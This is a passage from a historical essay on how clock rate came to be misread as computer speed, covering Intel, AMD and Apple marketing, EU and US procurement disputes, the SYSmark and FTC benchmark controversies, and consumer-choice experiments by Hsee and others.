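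AMD's Athlon was a tougher competitor. *Intel Pentium 4 1.4GHz & 1.5GHz* (Shimpi, 2000), published on launch day, compared the new chips with Athlons at 1 and 1.2 GHz. The 1.5-GHz Pentium 4 led by 12 percent in the game Quake III Arena, which benefited from its fast connection to memory, but the 1.2-GHz Athlon was 10 percent faster in Unreal Tournament. On a suite of high-end applications, the Pentium 4 barely beat a 1-GHz Athlon that cost almost half as much. It also scored slightly below the 1-GHz Pentium III on the office suite SYSmark 2000, even with the same type of memory, and Shimpi warned that it would be a downgrade for many home and office users. On a synthetic test in HotHardware's *Pentium 4 Bench Test*, the chip was only marginally ahead of its 1-GHz rivals on whole-number work and about 25 percent ahead on floating point.

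Shimpi advised readers to wait and thought the Pentium 4 would need at least 2 GHz to compete. Intel raised the clock rate quickly. By July 2002, a 2.53-GHz Pentium 4 and a machine with two 1.67-GHz Athlons were each winning some of the tests in a set of graphics tests, according to the USS Clueless blog post *Megahertz Myth* (2002).

The Pentium 4 is the clearest case of a maker shaping a product to reach a high clock rate. Whether this hurt buyers depends on when they bought it and what software they ran. An early buyer who chose it over a 1.2-GHz Athlon because of its clock rate paid more and often got a slower computer. Two years later, the same design was competitive. The tests do not establish that Intel wanted a high clock rate for its own sake, since its engineers expected it to make programs run faster, and eventually it did.

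### Apple's demonstration

Apple had more reason than most companies to criticize clock rate as a measure of performance, because the PowerPC G4 chips in its computers ran at about half the rate of Intel's. In January 2001, Apple showed a 733-MHz G4 applying 140 Photoshop operations to a film poster in 24 seconds, while a 1.5-GHz Pentium 4 took 36 seconds. The University of Utah's notes on the event, *Keynote Address*, already include the phrase "megahertz myth".

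The better-known presentation followed on July 18. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had an 867-MHz G4 and a 1.7-GHz Pentium 4 do the same task. The G4 finished in 45 seconds and the Pentium 4 in 82. Multiplying time by clock rate gives the number of cycles each chip used:

G4: 45 × 0.867 billion = 39 billion cycles

Pentium 4: 82 × 1.7 billion = 139 billion cycles

The Pentium 4 needed 3.6 times as many cycles for the same job. Apple's hardware chief, Jon Rubinstein, then attributed this partly to pipeline length, since the G4 had seven stages and the Pentium 4 had 20. Low End Mac, in notes on the keynote, summarized his point as a longer pipeline taking more cycles to complete. That is true for a single instruction, but instructions overlap, so the extra stages add time only when something interrupts the flow. In the invented program above, raising the penalty from 7 cycles to 20 would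 increase total cycles by only 12 percent.

Most of the difference must have come from elsewhere, probably from the number of instructions each chip ran. The G4 had special instructions that applied one operation to several pieces of data at once, which suits image editing. The Pentium 4 had its own version, but the blogger behind USS Clueless wrote that Photoshop 6.0 did not use it.

Apple chose the task, and outsiders could not repeat the test. In its press release that day, Apple (2001) claimed that a different model, with two 800-MHz processors, was "up to 83 percent faster" than the Pentium 4 in Photoshop. The single-processor machine on stage had been 82 percent faster, so either the tasks differed or the second processor added almost nothing. Apple described its tasks only as "commonly used operations".

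In June 2000 Diefendorff had already ridiculed an earlier Apple campaign for using a benchmark he considered self-serving to call PowerPC chips twice as fast as the Pentium III. USS Clueless, a blog openly hostile to Apple, complained that the company never disclosed the filters, the original image file or the PC's memory and operating system for its January 2001 demonstration. The blogger added that the Windows version of Photoshop 6.0 had shipped with leftover debugging code, which typically made it about three times slower than the previous version until Adobe fixed it. If so, the code could account for all of Apple's lead in the January demonstration. In all the July 2002 graphics tests, both PCs were well ahead of a Mac with two 1-GHz G4s, though by then PCs had faster memory and much higher clock rates than in 2001.

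The demonstration still proved that a chip with half the clock rate can win, but not that Macs were faster in general. Coffee (2001), in *Clock Speed Is Not Output*, treated these as separate claims. He praised Apple for trying to stop buyers from relying on megahertz, and cited tests from a Mac enthusiasts' site in which two 500-MHz G4s beat a 1-GHz Athlon and a 1.4-GHz Pentium 4. But he agreed with the site that the Athlon won overall when price and performance were considered together.

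### AMD's model numbers

In the summer of 2001, AMD told reviewers that it was time to take a lead in teaching ordinary buyers that clock rate isn't everything. In October it launched the Athlon XP under "model numbers" instead, naming the 1.33, 1.40, 1.47 and 1.53 GHz chips 1500+, 1600+, 1700+ and 1800+. Shimpi (2001), in *AMD's Athlon XP*, called this a return to the old performance rating and said that AMD wanted people to see 1800+ and think of 1.8 GHz, which some were already doing. Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters* reported that AMD also required makers of approved motherboards to hide the true clock rate on the startup screen and show only the model number.

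eWeek, citing unnamed sources, reported that AMD derived the numbers from 14 benchmarks covering 34 applications, giving equal weight to office work, games and visual computing. The P-rating had relied on a single suite. According to eWeek, the Athlon XP 1800+ was measured against a 1.8-GHz Pentium 4. InternetNews' *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon* reported AMD's official position that the numbers compared the chip with earlier Athlons. But the fastest of those ran at 1.4 GHz, so on AMD's account 1800+ referred to a processor that was not on sale.

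AMD's model numbers did not overstate the performance of the first chips that carried them. Tom's Hardware found that the 1.53-GHz model matched or beat a Pentium 4 with a clock rate almost a third higher, and thought it deserved to be called a 1900+ or even a 2000+. AMD had left room in its ratings for Intel's next version of the Pentium 4. By 2003 the basis for the ratings looked weaker. Tom's Hardware's *High-Flying* objected that AMD still based the scale on the old 1.4-GHz Athlon, used 37 benchmarks that were up to four years old, and had replaced a file in one of them.

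AMD presented the model numbers as a stopgap. Its True Performance Initiative was supposed to explain performance to customers and "help define a new, more accurate measure" (AMD, 2001). In the second part of its ITBusiness.ca article, IDC wanted any such measure to be as easy to understand as clock speed. Meanwhile, the model numbers reinforced the habit the initiative was supposed to correct, because they made sense only to someone who already took gigahertz to mean speed.

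### Heat and the end of the race

The power a processor uses depends on its clock rate and on the square of its voltage:

power ≈ switched capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

A chip usually needs more voltage to run reliably at a higher clock rate, so its power use rises faster than the clock rate. If a 20 percent faster clock needed 10 percent more voltage, power use would rise by 45 percent (1.2 × 1.1²). Nearly all of that power turns into heat.

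Laptops reached the limit before desktops did, because the power that heats a chip also drains the battery. In the spring of 2001, engineers from Intel's Haifa office proposed designing a laptop chip from scratch to use less battery power. Intel's management backed the idea, and the team had to improve performance while staying within a limit on clock rate. Intel launched the chip in March 2003 as the Pentium M. It used less than a third of the power of earlier laptop chips and performed about as well at 1.7 GHz as they did at 2.4 GHz, according to *Change of Pace* (Clark, 2003), a Wall Street Journal report on Intel's recovery.

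Intel kept raising the clock rate of its desktop chips until 2004. In May of that year it canceled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and moved to chips with two processor cores (Singer, 2004, *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*). Two cores can do more total work at a lower clock rate if the software can divide the job between them. The first Pentium 4 had used 55 watts. Intel's president, Paul Otellini, said that without the change the company would have hit a "power wall" and that "you just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*.

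That October Intel also canceled a 4-GHz Pentium 4, leaving 3.8 GHz as the top of the range. The limit was not strictly physical, since hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz, and the analyst Dean McCarron told reporters that Intel could probably have made a 4-GHz chip. He estimated that Intel would have sold only a few thousand before dual-core chips arrived, far too few to repay the cost of testing, according to CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* (2004). Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* reported that Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologized for the cancellation before an audience of 4,000.

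The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) predicted that Intel would pass 4 GHz in 2006. In July 2006, Intel instead launched the Core 2, whose design grew out of the Pentium M and whose fastest version ran at 2.93 GHz. Intel's publicity led with benchmark records, though its fact sheet still mentioned gigahertz in a comparison with a chip from 1971. The records included a SPECint2000 score of 3,099, compared with 535 in Intel's launch announcement for the 1.5-GHz Pentium 4. The score had risen almost sixfold, while the clock rate had not quite doubled. Both scores come from Intel, and better compilers explain some of the increase, but the gap is too wide for compilers alone.

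### Did buyers learn, or did makers stop advertising the number?

Intel began removing clock rate from its product names before either cancellation. In March 2004 it announced three-digit numbers for new chips, with the 300s for the cheap Celeron line, the 500s for the Pentium 4 and the 700s for its premium mobile chips. According to Hachman (2004), in *Intel To Play Down Clock Speeds in New Naming Plan*, Intel had planned the change for more than two years and still encouraged PC makers to list the clock rate among other features. If so, Intel was planning the change by about the beginning of 2002, when it could still raise clock rates, and it raised those of its desktop chips six times that year. However, this account came from Intel, which had reason to present the change as long planned. CDRinfo noted that Intel executives' speeches about moving beyond megahertz had often come shortly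 before announcements of faster chips.

By 2004 Intel had the same problem with clock rate as AMD and Apple, but within its own product range. Tom's Hardware's *Welcome The Latecomer* pointed out that a 2-GHz Pentium M could beat a 3-GHz Pentium 4 in some applications, which would make the Pentium 4 hard to sell by clock rate.

Intel's new model numbers did not teach buyers how to compare the Pentium M with the Pentium 4. Intel officials said consumers would learn a chip's clock rate, cache size and connection speed from a number such as 550 (Burt, 2004, *Intel Changes Scheme for Naming Chips*), but buyers would have had to look up all three. Intel also said the numbers did not indicate performance. A 1.8-GHz Pentium M became the 745 and a 3.6-GHz Pentium 4 became the 560 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel: Processors are not just about Gigahertz*). A buyer who assumed the 745 was faster because its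 number was higher was using the scheme in a way Intel had not intended.

It would have been hard to devise a single number that compared processors fairly. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that a few technical characteristics explained 99 percent of the differences between processors on common benchmarks. But the effect of each characteristic varied greatly between benchmarks, so any fixed weighting would have suited some buyers better than others.

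The best evidence about buyers' behavior comes from the Pentium M. Intel charged $182 more for the 1.7-GHz version than for 2.4-GHz laptop chips of similar performance, and shipments still nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2003. Evidently a chip with a lower clock rate could sell at a higher price. But Intel was spending $300 million to advertise Centrino, a package of the chip with wireless networking, and subsidizing computer makers that used the whole package. The commercials showed people catching up on email in airports, with little about performance. Clark's account suggests that buyers wanted wireless access and longer battery life, so the sales don't show that they had learned to give clock rate less weight.

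By the late 1990s, most PC users also no longer needed the newest chip for office work and the web, according to Clark. *PC Makers Hit Speed Bumps; Being Faster May Not Matter*, a newspaper report from about the beginning of 2002, described slowing growth in the industry despite rapidly improving chips. It cited industry analysts for a fourfold rise in typical performance over three years, from PCs at 500 to 600 MHz to ones above 2 GHz. That figure is just the increase in clock rate, so even industry analysts were still treating megahertz as a measure of speed. The real gain was probably smaller, because the Pentium 4 did less per cycle on most work than the Pentium III in the older machines.

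There is little direct evidence of what consumers knew about megahertz. In a 2003 survey sponsored by AMD, 65 percent of more than 1,500 people in China, Japan, Britain and the United States picked the right definition of megahertz from three options, according to domain-b's *Survey* (2003). If everyone had guessed, about a third would have been right, which suggests that about half knew the definition. Even someone who knows it can still think that megahertz measures a computer's overall speed. Techdirt's *Tech Talk Intimidates Buyers* (2003) observed that the survey suited AMD, because the company had long trailed Intel in clock rate.

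The specialist press did change its advice, at least after the chips had changed. GCN's *Quick to the core(s)* (May 2006) tested seven dual-core laptops for American government buyers and concluded that clock speed mattered little, if at all. In September 2007 PC Pitstop surveyed visitors to its website, who were probably more interested in computers than most people. Nine in ten said they knew the size of their PC's memory and hard disk, but only 67 percent knew its clock rate. Without an earlier survey for comparison, this can't show whether fewer people knew their clock rate than before. PC Pitstop noted that the details people knew best were the ones PC makers advertised.

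## Governments that bought by clock rate, and the benchmark that replaced it, 2003 to 2014

Public tenders are firmer evidence of how people chose computers than surveys are, because an authority has to buy by the requirements it writes into a tender. In October 2003 AMD complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU procurement law, that public bodies were favoring one processor brand. Evertiq's *AMD welcomes European move toward more competitives* gives AMD's account. The complaint led to legal action against at least seven countries and new purchasing rules in several more. Most of the new rules steered public buyers toward benchmarks, but the best known benchmark, SYSmark, was soon disputed too.

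### What the tenders asked for

By April 2004 the European Commission had opened formal proceedings against Germany and Italy. Its spokesman, Jonathan Todd, said that thousands of tenders across the EU specified Intel chips, by name or indirectly (The Irish Times, *Intel tenders under scrutiny*). In October the Commission sent letters of formal notice, the first stage of proceedings, to France, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden (European Commission, 2004). According to Evertiq's *Four EU-countries favor Intel* (2004), the buyers included the universities of Jyväskylä and Tampere in Finland and the city of Amsterdam, which had asked for "Intel" or "Intel or equivalent" processors. Several Swedish municipalities had asked for a Pentium or for Centrino, Intel's laptop package.

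In 2006, the European Commission had information on 25 Spanish tenders for PCs, laptops and servers, from every level of government. Some of the authorities asked for particular Intel chips, some for "Intel or equivalent", and some for a minimum clock rate. The Commission's press release, *Europese Commissie*, does not give the number of tenders that used each wording. That December, the Commission sent Spain a reasoned opinion, the second stage of the process (European Commission, 2006). If Spain did not reply satisfactorily within two months, the Commission could take the case to the European Court of Justice.

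The missing count matters because only an authority that set a bare minimum clock rate was treating megahertz as a measure of speed across different designs. An authority that asked for a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 was choosing within a family of chips, where clock rate is a fair guide to speed. Its fault was to shut out other makers, and some officials may not have intended to do so. The Register's *Germany bans 'Intel only' IT tenders* noted that "Intel CPUs" was often shorthand for x86 processors or a level of performance, and that nobody had accused Intel of any part in the favoritism. The tenders therefore show that some public bodies made the same mistake as consumers, but they don't show how many did.

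A minimum clock rate could easily exclude a fast chip. A requirement of 2 GHz would have ruled out AMD's 1.53-GHz Athlon XP and Intel's 1.7-GHz Pentium M, both of which could match Intel chips with much higher clock rates.

American agencies wrote similar tenders. AMD commissioned McAfee, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, to study them, and his *Improving Federal Procurement* (2006) reviewed about 2,500 federal solicitations for computer equipment. Of the relevant ones posted in 2004, 69 percent named a processor brand, either as a requirement or as the standard that an equivalent chip had to meet. A few of the solicitations he reviewed named AMD. The 69 percent doesn't measure how many specified a clock rate, but several of the examples specify both a brand and a clock rate. In one, an agency buying up to 95 servers asked for an Intel processor with "at least 2.8 Mhz",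 presumably meaning gigahertz.

### Why the Commission objected

The Commission objected to brand names and clock rates on separate legal grounds. Under the EU directive on public supply contracts, 93/36/EEC, an authority could name a brand only if no other description was precise enough and clear to bidders. The Commission held that this exception did not cover processors, because an authority could state the type of processor and the performance it needed. It could measure that performance with benchmarks from industry consortia or independent testing firms.

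For the same reason, the Commission objected to "Intel or equivalent". McAfee explained that adding "or equal" to a brand name gave competitors little protection, because only suppliers offering another brand had to prove that their chips were equivalent. The named brand was also the safer choice for the official in charge.

Requiring a minimum clock rate does not specify a brand, so in these cases the Commission relied on Article 28 of the EC Treaty, which prohibited barriers to trade between member states. It argued that clock rate alone is not enough to judge a computer's performance. A minimum rate could therefore exclude one maker's chips without ensuring that the buyer got a faster machine. Todd told reporters that an authority could specify performance but could not set "a specification that can only be met by one manufacturer", according to CRN's *EU Probes Government Procurement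 Favoring Intel-based Computers*.

In the Spanish case the Commission said that a fair assessment of some brands had to include instructions per cycle as well as clock rate. Multiplying the two gives instructions per second, which was a fairly good way to compare Intel's PC chips with AMD's, because both could run the same x86 programs and so executed nearly the same number of instructions. But instructions per cycle varies with the software, so an authority could not simply set a minimum in a tender and in practice needed a benchmark.

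Governments began to act on this reasoning although no court had endorsed it. A letter of formal notice and a reasoned opinion give only the Commission's view of the law, but most of the countries concerned changed their guidance anyway.

### The new purchasing rules

France changed its policy in May 2004, and Italy, Sweden and Belgium followed. In December the German economy ministry published guidance stating that naming a brand was "always illegal" and that clock rate was only one of several things that determine a processor's performance. Its model wording specified a PC with an x86 processor that met the minimum score on either of two benchmarks. Italy's public procurement agency for IT, CNIPA, chose SYSmark 2004 to evaluate desktop computers.

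Britain's Office of Government Commerce issued a page of guidance in August 2005, although Britain was not under investigation. According to The Register's *UK.gov IT procurement to be discrimination-free*, public bodies could no longer set minimum clock speeds, but they could set a minimum score on an independent benchmark, provided that the score did not discriminate. The Engineer reported that the office also banned minimum cache sizes and minimum speeds for the front-side bus, the chip's main link to the rest of the computer, because these "do not directly relate to performance". eWeek's *UK Moves to Improve Processor Competition* (2005) quoted the office's warning that authorities that ignored the rules were at serious risk of legal proceedings.

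In April 2005, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to stop naming processor brands and either set a performance benchmark or describe the applications a computer had to run (Safavian and Evans, 2005, *Use of Brand Name Specifications*). The memo did not mention clock rates. It gave agencies more flexibility than a single minimum score would, since they could choose a benchmark for a particular function, such as office applications or mail servers.

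New rules did not immediately change what officials wrote. In October 2004 the Commission was still asking France for evidence that its authorities were following the policy of that May. In the United States, the budget office repeated its instructions in 2006, but Denett (2007), in *Appropriate Use of Brand Name or Equal Purchase Descriptions*, was still concerned that agencies were not publishing the required justifications for naming brands. Clock rate was also losing importance because Intel had begun to replace it with model numbers in 2004. In a January 2005 solicitation that McAfee quotes, an agency asked for a "Pentium M Processor 765", specifying the brand but no longer the clock rate.

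AMD's supporters made large claims for the savings. The Commission's figure, which AMD repeated, was that open competition had cut prices by about 30 percent, but this came from a study of public procurement in general, not of computers. McAfee estimated that the US government would save $281 million to $563 million by dropping brand names. Those are present values, meaning that he converted future savings into a single sum today. He used interest rates of 6 and 3 percent, and both totals are consistent with the same saving of about $17 million a year, continued forever:

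$17 million ÷ 0.06 ≈ $283 million

$17 million ÷ 0.03 ≈ $567 million

He estimated the saving at $2.2 million a year for the Air Force, which had required Intel chips in its bulk computer purchases until 2005. These sums are modest for a government of that size, and he estimated them as a consultant to the company that stood to gain.

Governments corrected the mistake in their tenders largely because AMD was losing sales and could invoke a law against discriminatory requirements. Officials probably didn't work out the problem for themselves, since many had to be told more than once. Consumers who compared computers by megahertz had no such law to invoke.

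### SYSmark and the Pentium 4 lawsuit

SYSmark was an obvious candidate to replace clock rate. It ran real office and media programs, and its publisher, the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), was a non-profit consortium that included both Intel and AMD. AMD welcomed the move to benchmarks. In *EC Sides With AMD in Brand-Name Issue*, its lobbyist Steve Kester said that government agencies were now citing industry-standard benchmarks such as SYSmark. In his study for AMD, McAfee recommended BAPCo and wrote that the independence of such organizations removed the worry about preferential treatment.

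Some Pentium 4 buyers already disputed that independence. In March 2004, the year Italy chose SYSmark, they brought a class action against Intel and Hewlett-Packard over an earlier version. They alleged that Intel had secretly written benchmarks that favored the Pentium 4 and released them under the name of an independent third party, according to Truth in Advertising. The plaintiffs said the tests, SYSmark 2001 and WebMark 2001, made the Pentium 4 look better than the Pentium III and the Athlon, according to HotHardware's *Intel Settles In Class Action Suit, Paying $15 To Pentium 4 Customers*.

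There was some reason for suspicion, because the first Pentium 4 had lost narrowly to the Pentium III on SYSmark 2000 and a clear win on the next version would have been a turnaround. It could also have had an innocent explanation, since the Pentium 4 had new instructions that older programs did not use and its clock rate rose quickly during 2001.

The parties settled the case the day before the trial was due to start in June 2014, after ten years of litigation, according to *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Gibbs Mura. Intel agreed to pay $15 to each eligible buyer who filed a claim and to donate $4 million in cash or computer products to non-profits. Intel and HP denied wrongdoing, and Intel maintained that the benchmarks had measured the Pentium 4 fairly.

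### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In December 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a related accusation about Intel's compiler, as part of a much larger antitrust case against Intel. Software built with this compiler could check which company had made the processor it was running on. It used the fastest instructions available on an Intel chip, but might use slower ones on another maker's chip, even if that chip could also run the fast ones.

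The FTC's *Complaint* (2009) alleged that Intel redesigned its compiler in about 2003 in response to AMD's Opteron, a new server chip. Several benchmark organizations, including BAPCo, then adopted tests containing programs built with the compiler. Intel had not told them about the change, so slow results appeared to be the AMD chip's fault. The FTC also objected to Intel's advertising, which in 2008 cited SYSmark 2007 to describe one of its chips as 27 percent faster than an AMD chip. According to the FTC, the test did not reliably measure productivity. Intel also recommended the benchmark in a white paper that, the FTC said, was meant to help governments write specifications for computers.

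Intel denied the charges. It said industry bodies had developed the benchmarks in a fair and open process, and that the 27 percent result was correct and had been published with a detailed description of both machines. AMD had itself endorsed SYSmark 2007 in a similar white paper. Intel also said that its compiler consistently made programs run faster on other makers' chips than competing compilers did.

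The benchmark could be skewed even if that last point is true. Suppose a program built with an ordinary compiler takes 100 seconds on both an Intel chip and an AMD chip. Built with Intel's compiler, it takes 80 seconds on the Intel chip and 95 on the AMD chip. Intel's compiler sped up the AMD chip, but a benchmark containing this program would show the Intel chip as 19 percent faster (95 ÷ 80). If the AMD chip could have run the code that the Intel chip ran, the difference comes from the compiler.

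The slower result would have been accurate for an office whose programs were built with Intel's compiler. Intel argued that the charge was unimportant because it was a minor player in compilers, with a market share below 10 percent. But if few programs used Intel's compiler, a benchmark that relied on it was less representative of the software people ran.

The FTC and Intel settled in August 2010. FTC (2010) noted that a consent agreement is not an admission of a violation, so this dispute too ended without a ruling on the facts. The FTC had no power to fine Intel for antitrust violations, but Intel had to set aside up to $10 million to reimburse software developers who had relied on its statements about the compiler and wanted to rebuild their programs with a different one.

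Under the final order, whenever Intel cited a benchmark, it had to warn that the software "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors". The warning named SYSmark and MobileMark, BAPCo's test for laptops, and included advice to consult other tests. If an advertisement was too small for the warning, Intel could print a web address instead. The FTC said in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) that it wanted buyers to rely on several benchmarks. The order bound only Intel, so BAPCo did not have to change its tests, and governments that required a minimum SYSmark score in their tenders could continue to do so.

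### AMD leaves the consortium

On June 21, 2011, AMD (2011) announced that it had resigned from BAPCo and would not endorse the new SYSmark 2012. The test had 18 applications and 390 measurements, but AMD said that seven applications and less than 10 percent of the measurements dominated the score. It also said that the test gave too much weight to text recognition and file compression and virtually ignored the graphics processor. AMD's marketing chief, Nigel Dessau, claimed that SYSmark had led governments worldwide to overspend by about $8 billion, according to CDRinfo's *AMD Will Not Endorse BAPCo's SYSmark 2012 Benchmark, BAPCo Responds*. Five years earlier, a consultant for AMD had recommended SYSmark to the US government as a way to save money.

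AMD's interests had changed in the meantime. Its latest chips combined a processor with graphics circuitry much stronger than Intel's, so a test that gave graphics more weight would have favored them. Walton (2011), in *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns*, pointed this out but thought AMD's complaint had merit. SYSmark 2012 used outdated browsers, Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3.6, whose newer versions used the graphics processor to display web pages. Walton also thought that almost any current computer was fast enough for 90 percent of users, and that most would gain more from a solid-state drive than from a faster processor. If so, a public body that demanded a high score for ordinary office PCs was wasting money, however the benchmark was weighted.

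BAPCo replied that each member had one vote, that AMD had voted for more than 80 percent of the development milestones, and that the consortium had supported every proposal AMD made for SYSmark 2012. BAPCo also denied AMD's claim that it had threatened to expel the company. The voting record weakens AMD's complaint but does not disprove it, since AMD could have supported most of the milestones and still been outvoted on the weights.

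Giving each member one vote was also a limited safeguard. The ten other members BAPCo listed included Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Lenovo, Sony and Toshiba, all large PC makers that depended on Intel as an essential supplier, according to the FTC. The FTC alleged that some of them feared retaliation if they bought too many chips from anyone else. There is no direct evidence that this affected how they voted. But Nvidia, which made graphics chips, and VIA, the third maker of x86 processors, left at about the same time as AMD. VIA's objections were much like AMD's, while Nvidia gave no reason. The departures left Intel as the only member that made PC processors.

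SYSmark was still a better basis for a tender than clock rate, because it timed a whole computer on programs that people used. But its history supports the claim that replacement numbers come from interested parties, and Intel was not the only one. AMD promoted SYSmark when the alternative was clock rate, and rejected it when its own chips had strengths that the test hardly measured. Public buyers could see the final score but could do little to judge the weights or the compiler behind it, and they had no vote in BAPCo unless they were members.

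German public buyers later helped set the standard. The industry association Bitkom (2023) publishes a guide to buying desktop PCs without naming brands. Its project group included employees of AMD, Intel and five PC makers, along with officials from the interior ministry's procurement office, the federal employment agency and the armed forces' equipment office. The group updates its suggested minimum scores as technology changes. Sellers also still advise public buyers directly. Intel, for example, offers a white paper called *The Role of Benchmarks in the Public Procurement of Personal Computers*.

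## Experiments on choosing by a number one cannot check, 1996 to 2026

Tenders and Intel's poll of about 1992 show that many people relied on clock rate, but not why they followed a number without knowing what it measures. Experiments can test explanations because a researcher can show different groups the same two products, tell only some groups the number, and compare the groups' choices.

### Why a number counts for more in a comparison

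A shopper who knew nothing about computers could not have said whether 33 MHz was fast, but could see that it was more than 25. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested how much this difference matters. Christopher Hsee, a researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, asked 116 students what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one. The essay site Read the Sequences gives their average offers:

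| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee argues that anyone can judge a torn cover, but most people don't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Once they see it next to a dictionary with 10,000 entries, they can use the number.

Hsee then asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades, according to *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999). Students who saw both offered the experienced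 candidate $33,200 and the other $31,200. Hsee also checked that the number of programs was harder to judge than the grade average. On a scale from 1 (no idea what the figure meant) to 4 (a clear idea), students averaged 2.1 for the programs and 3.7 for the grades.

In both experiments the overall reversal was far too large to explain by chance, but one of the two comparisons in each was less conclusive. If students had no real preference, a gap as large as the $4 between the dictionaries seen alone, or the $2,000 between the programmers seen together, would still occur about one time in ten.

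Like the number of entries in a dictionary, clock rate means little to a novice on its own, but it is easy to use when comparing computers labelled with their megahertz. Comparing the number of entries helped Hsee's students, though, because a music dictionary with twice as many is probably more useful. The experiments explain how people can come to rely on a number they don't understand, whether or not it is a good guide.

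The 1999 article also explains what a person must know to judge a score on its own. In its example, two business-school applicants score 610 and 590 on the GMAT, an admission test. An evaluator who knows nothing about the test and sees only one applicant will think about equally well of either. If the evaluator knows that the average is 600, the 610 looks good and the 590 looks bad. If the average is 500, both look good. The range matters too, since 20 points is a fifth of a range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of one from 400 to 800. By the same reasoning, a person who has never seen other models' results can't tell whether 86 percent on MMLU is impressive, but can easily tell that it is higher than 85 percent.

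### Cameras, towels and a change of unit

*Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people follow a number even when they can judge the product for themselves. In three of the five studies, participants experienced the products directly, and the specifications gave them little or no new information.

The best-known study used digital cameras. The participants were students at a Chinese university, and the researchers made both sample pictures from one photograph, editing one version to be sharper and the other to have more vivid colors, according to PCR's *Study*. The students believed that two different cameras had taken them. The researchers also told them that they would never print a photo larger than the samples, so any extra resolution would be of no use to them. Time's *Swaying Shoppers* reports what share of each group chose the camera with the sharper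 picture:

| What the students had to go on | Chose the sharper camera |
|---|---|
| The pictures only | 26% |
| The pictures, and resolution as dots along the diagonal | 51% |
| The pictures, and resolution in megapixels | 75% |

CBS News' *Study* raised an obvious objection, which is that more megapixels are generally a good thing and the students may just have been sensible. That could account for some of the rise from 26 percent. It can't easily account for the difference between 51 and 75 percent, because the two groups received the same fact in different units. The sharper camera had 4 megapixels and the other had 2, a ratio of 2 to 1. The number of dots along the diagonal grows only with the square root of the total:

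√(4 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.41

If the sharper camera has 2,900 dots on the diagonal, the other has about 2,050. The sharper camera's advantage is 41 percent in diagonal dots but 100 percent in total dots, and more students chose it when resolution was given in total dots. A maker that can choose the unit can therefore influence buyers without stating anything false.

Miles per gallon can mislead drivers in a similar way. Over 100 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 5 gallons (10 − 5). Replacing a car that does 25 with one that does 50 saves only 2 gallons (4 − 2), although the rating rises by 25 instead of 10. A driver who compared gallons per 100 miles would not need this calculation.

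In another of the 2009 studies, some participants produced the numbers themselves. One group handled two towels, one softer and the other better-looking, and 57 percent preferred the softer one. A separate group first drew a circle for each towel, larger for the softer one, and estimated the circles' areas. In that group, 83 percent chose the softer towel. The areas gave them no information about the towels beyond what they had already felt. But drawing the circles also made them think about softness just before they chose, so that attention to softness, rather than the numbers, might explain much of the increase.

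Later work makes that explanation more plausible. Kim (2025) ran seven preregistered experiments and found that product attributes influenced people's choices more when they had deliberately looked them up than when they were given them at the start. Kim attributes this to memory, because searching for a fact makes it easier to remember. If so, a buyer may give a clock rate or a test score more weight just because they looked it up.

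People in the 2009 studies did not necessarily like the products with better specifications more after choosing them, according to *We've got your number* (2008). Hsee and Zhang (2004) offer a reason for this kind of mismatch in *Distinction Bias*. People often compare several options when choosing, but then live with only one. The owner of a 1.7-GHz computer has no 1.5-GHz one to compare it with, and so has little opportunity to learn that the difference is hard to notice.

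These experiments differ greatly from buying a computer. Most participants were students who made one choice, or named a price for something imaginary, and lost little if they chose badly. A real buyer can ask a friend, return the product or choose differently next time. But other people's advice does not always help. In three studies by Liu and Karahanna (2017), features of online reviews had more influence on which product attributes people cared about than the attributes' relevance to their needs did.

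Laboratory findings on consumer choice in general also call for caution. In the well-known decoy effect, adding a third product that is similar to one of two others but worse is supposed to make people favor the one it resembles. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) describes a set of attempts to produce this effect with groups of 68 to 681 people, from MIT students to picnickers on the Fourth of July. None of them found it. The camera study tested a different effect, so these failures don't refute Hsee's results, but they are a reason not to assume that the 75 percent figure would hold in a shop.

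### Economists who went back to clock rate

Expertise might offer some protection. In research on phones, cameras, music players and laptops, Nam, Wang and Lee (2012), in *Product selection*, found that less knowledgeable consumers typically chose by differences that were easy to compare. Yet economists who specialized in computer prices gave up clock rate as a measure of performance and later returned to it. Triplett (2005), who had also surveyed the field in 1989, reviewed how this happened in *Performance Measures for Computers*.

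Economists need a performance measure because the price of a computer alone can't show whether computing has become cheaper. In Triplett's simplified example, a computer costs $400,000 and a better one later replaces it at $600,000. He supposes that the market pays 0.7 percent more for each 1 percent of extra performance. The change in price, after allowing for performance, is then

new price ÷ (old price × (1 + 0.7 × gain in performance))

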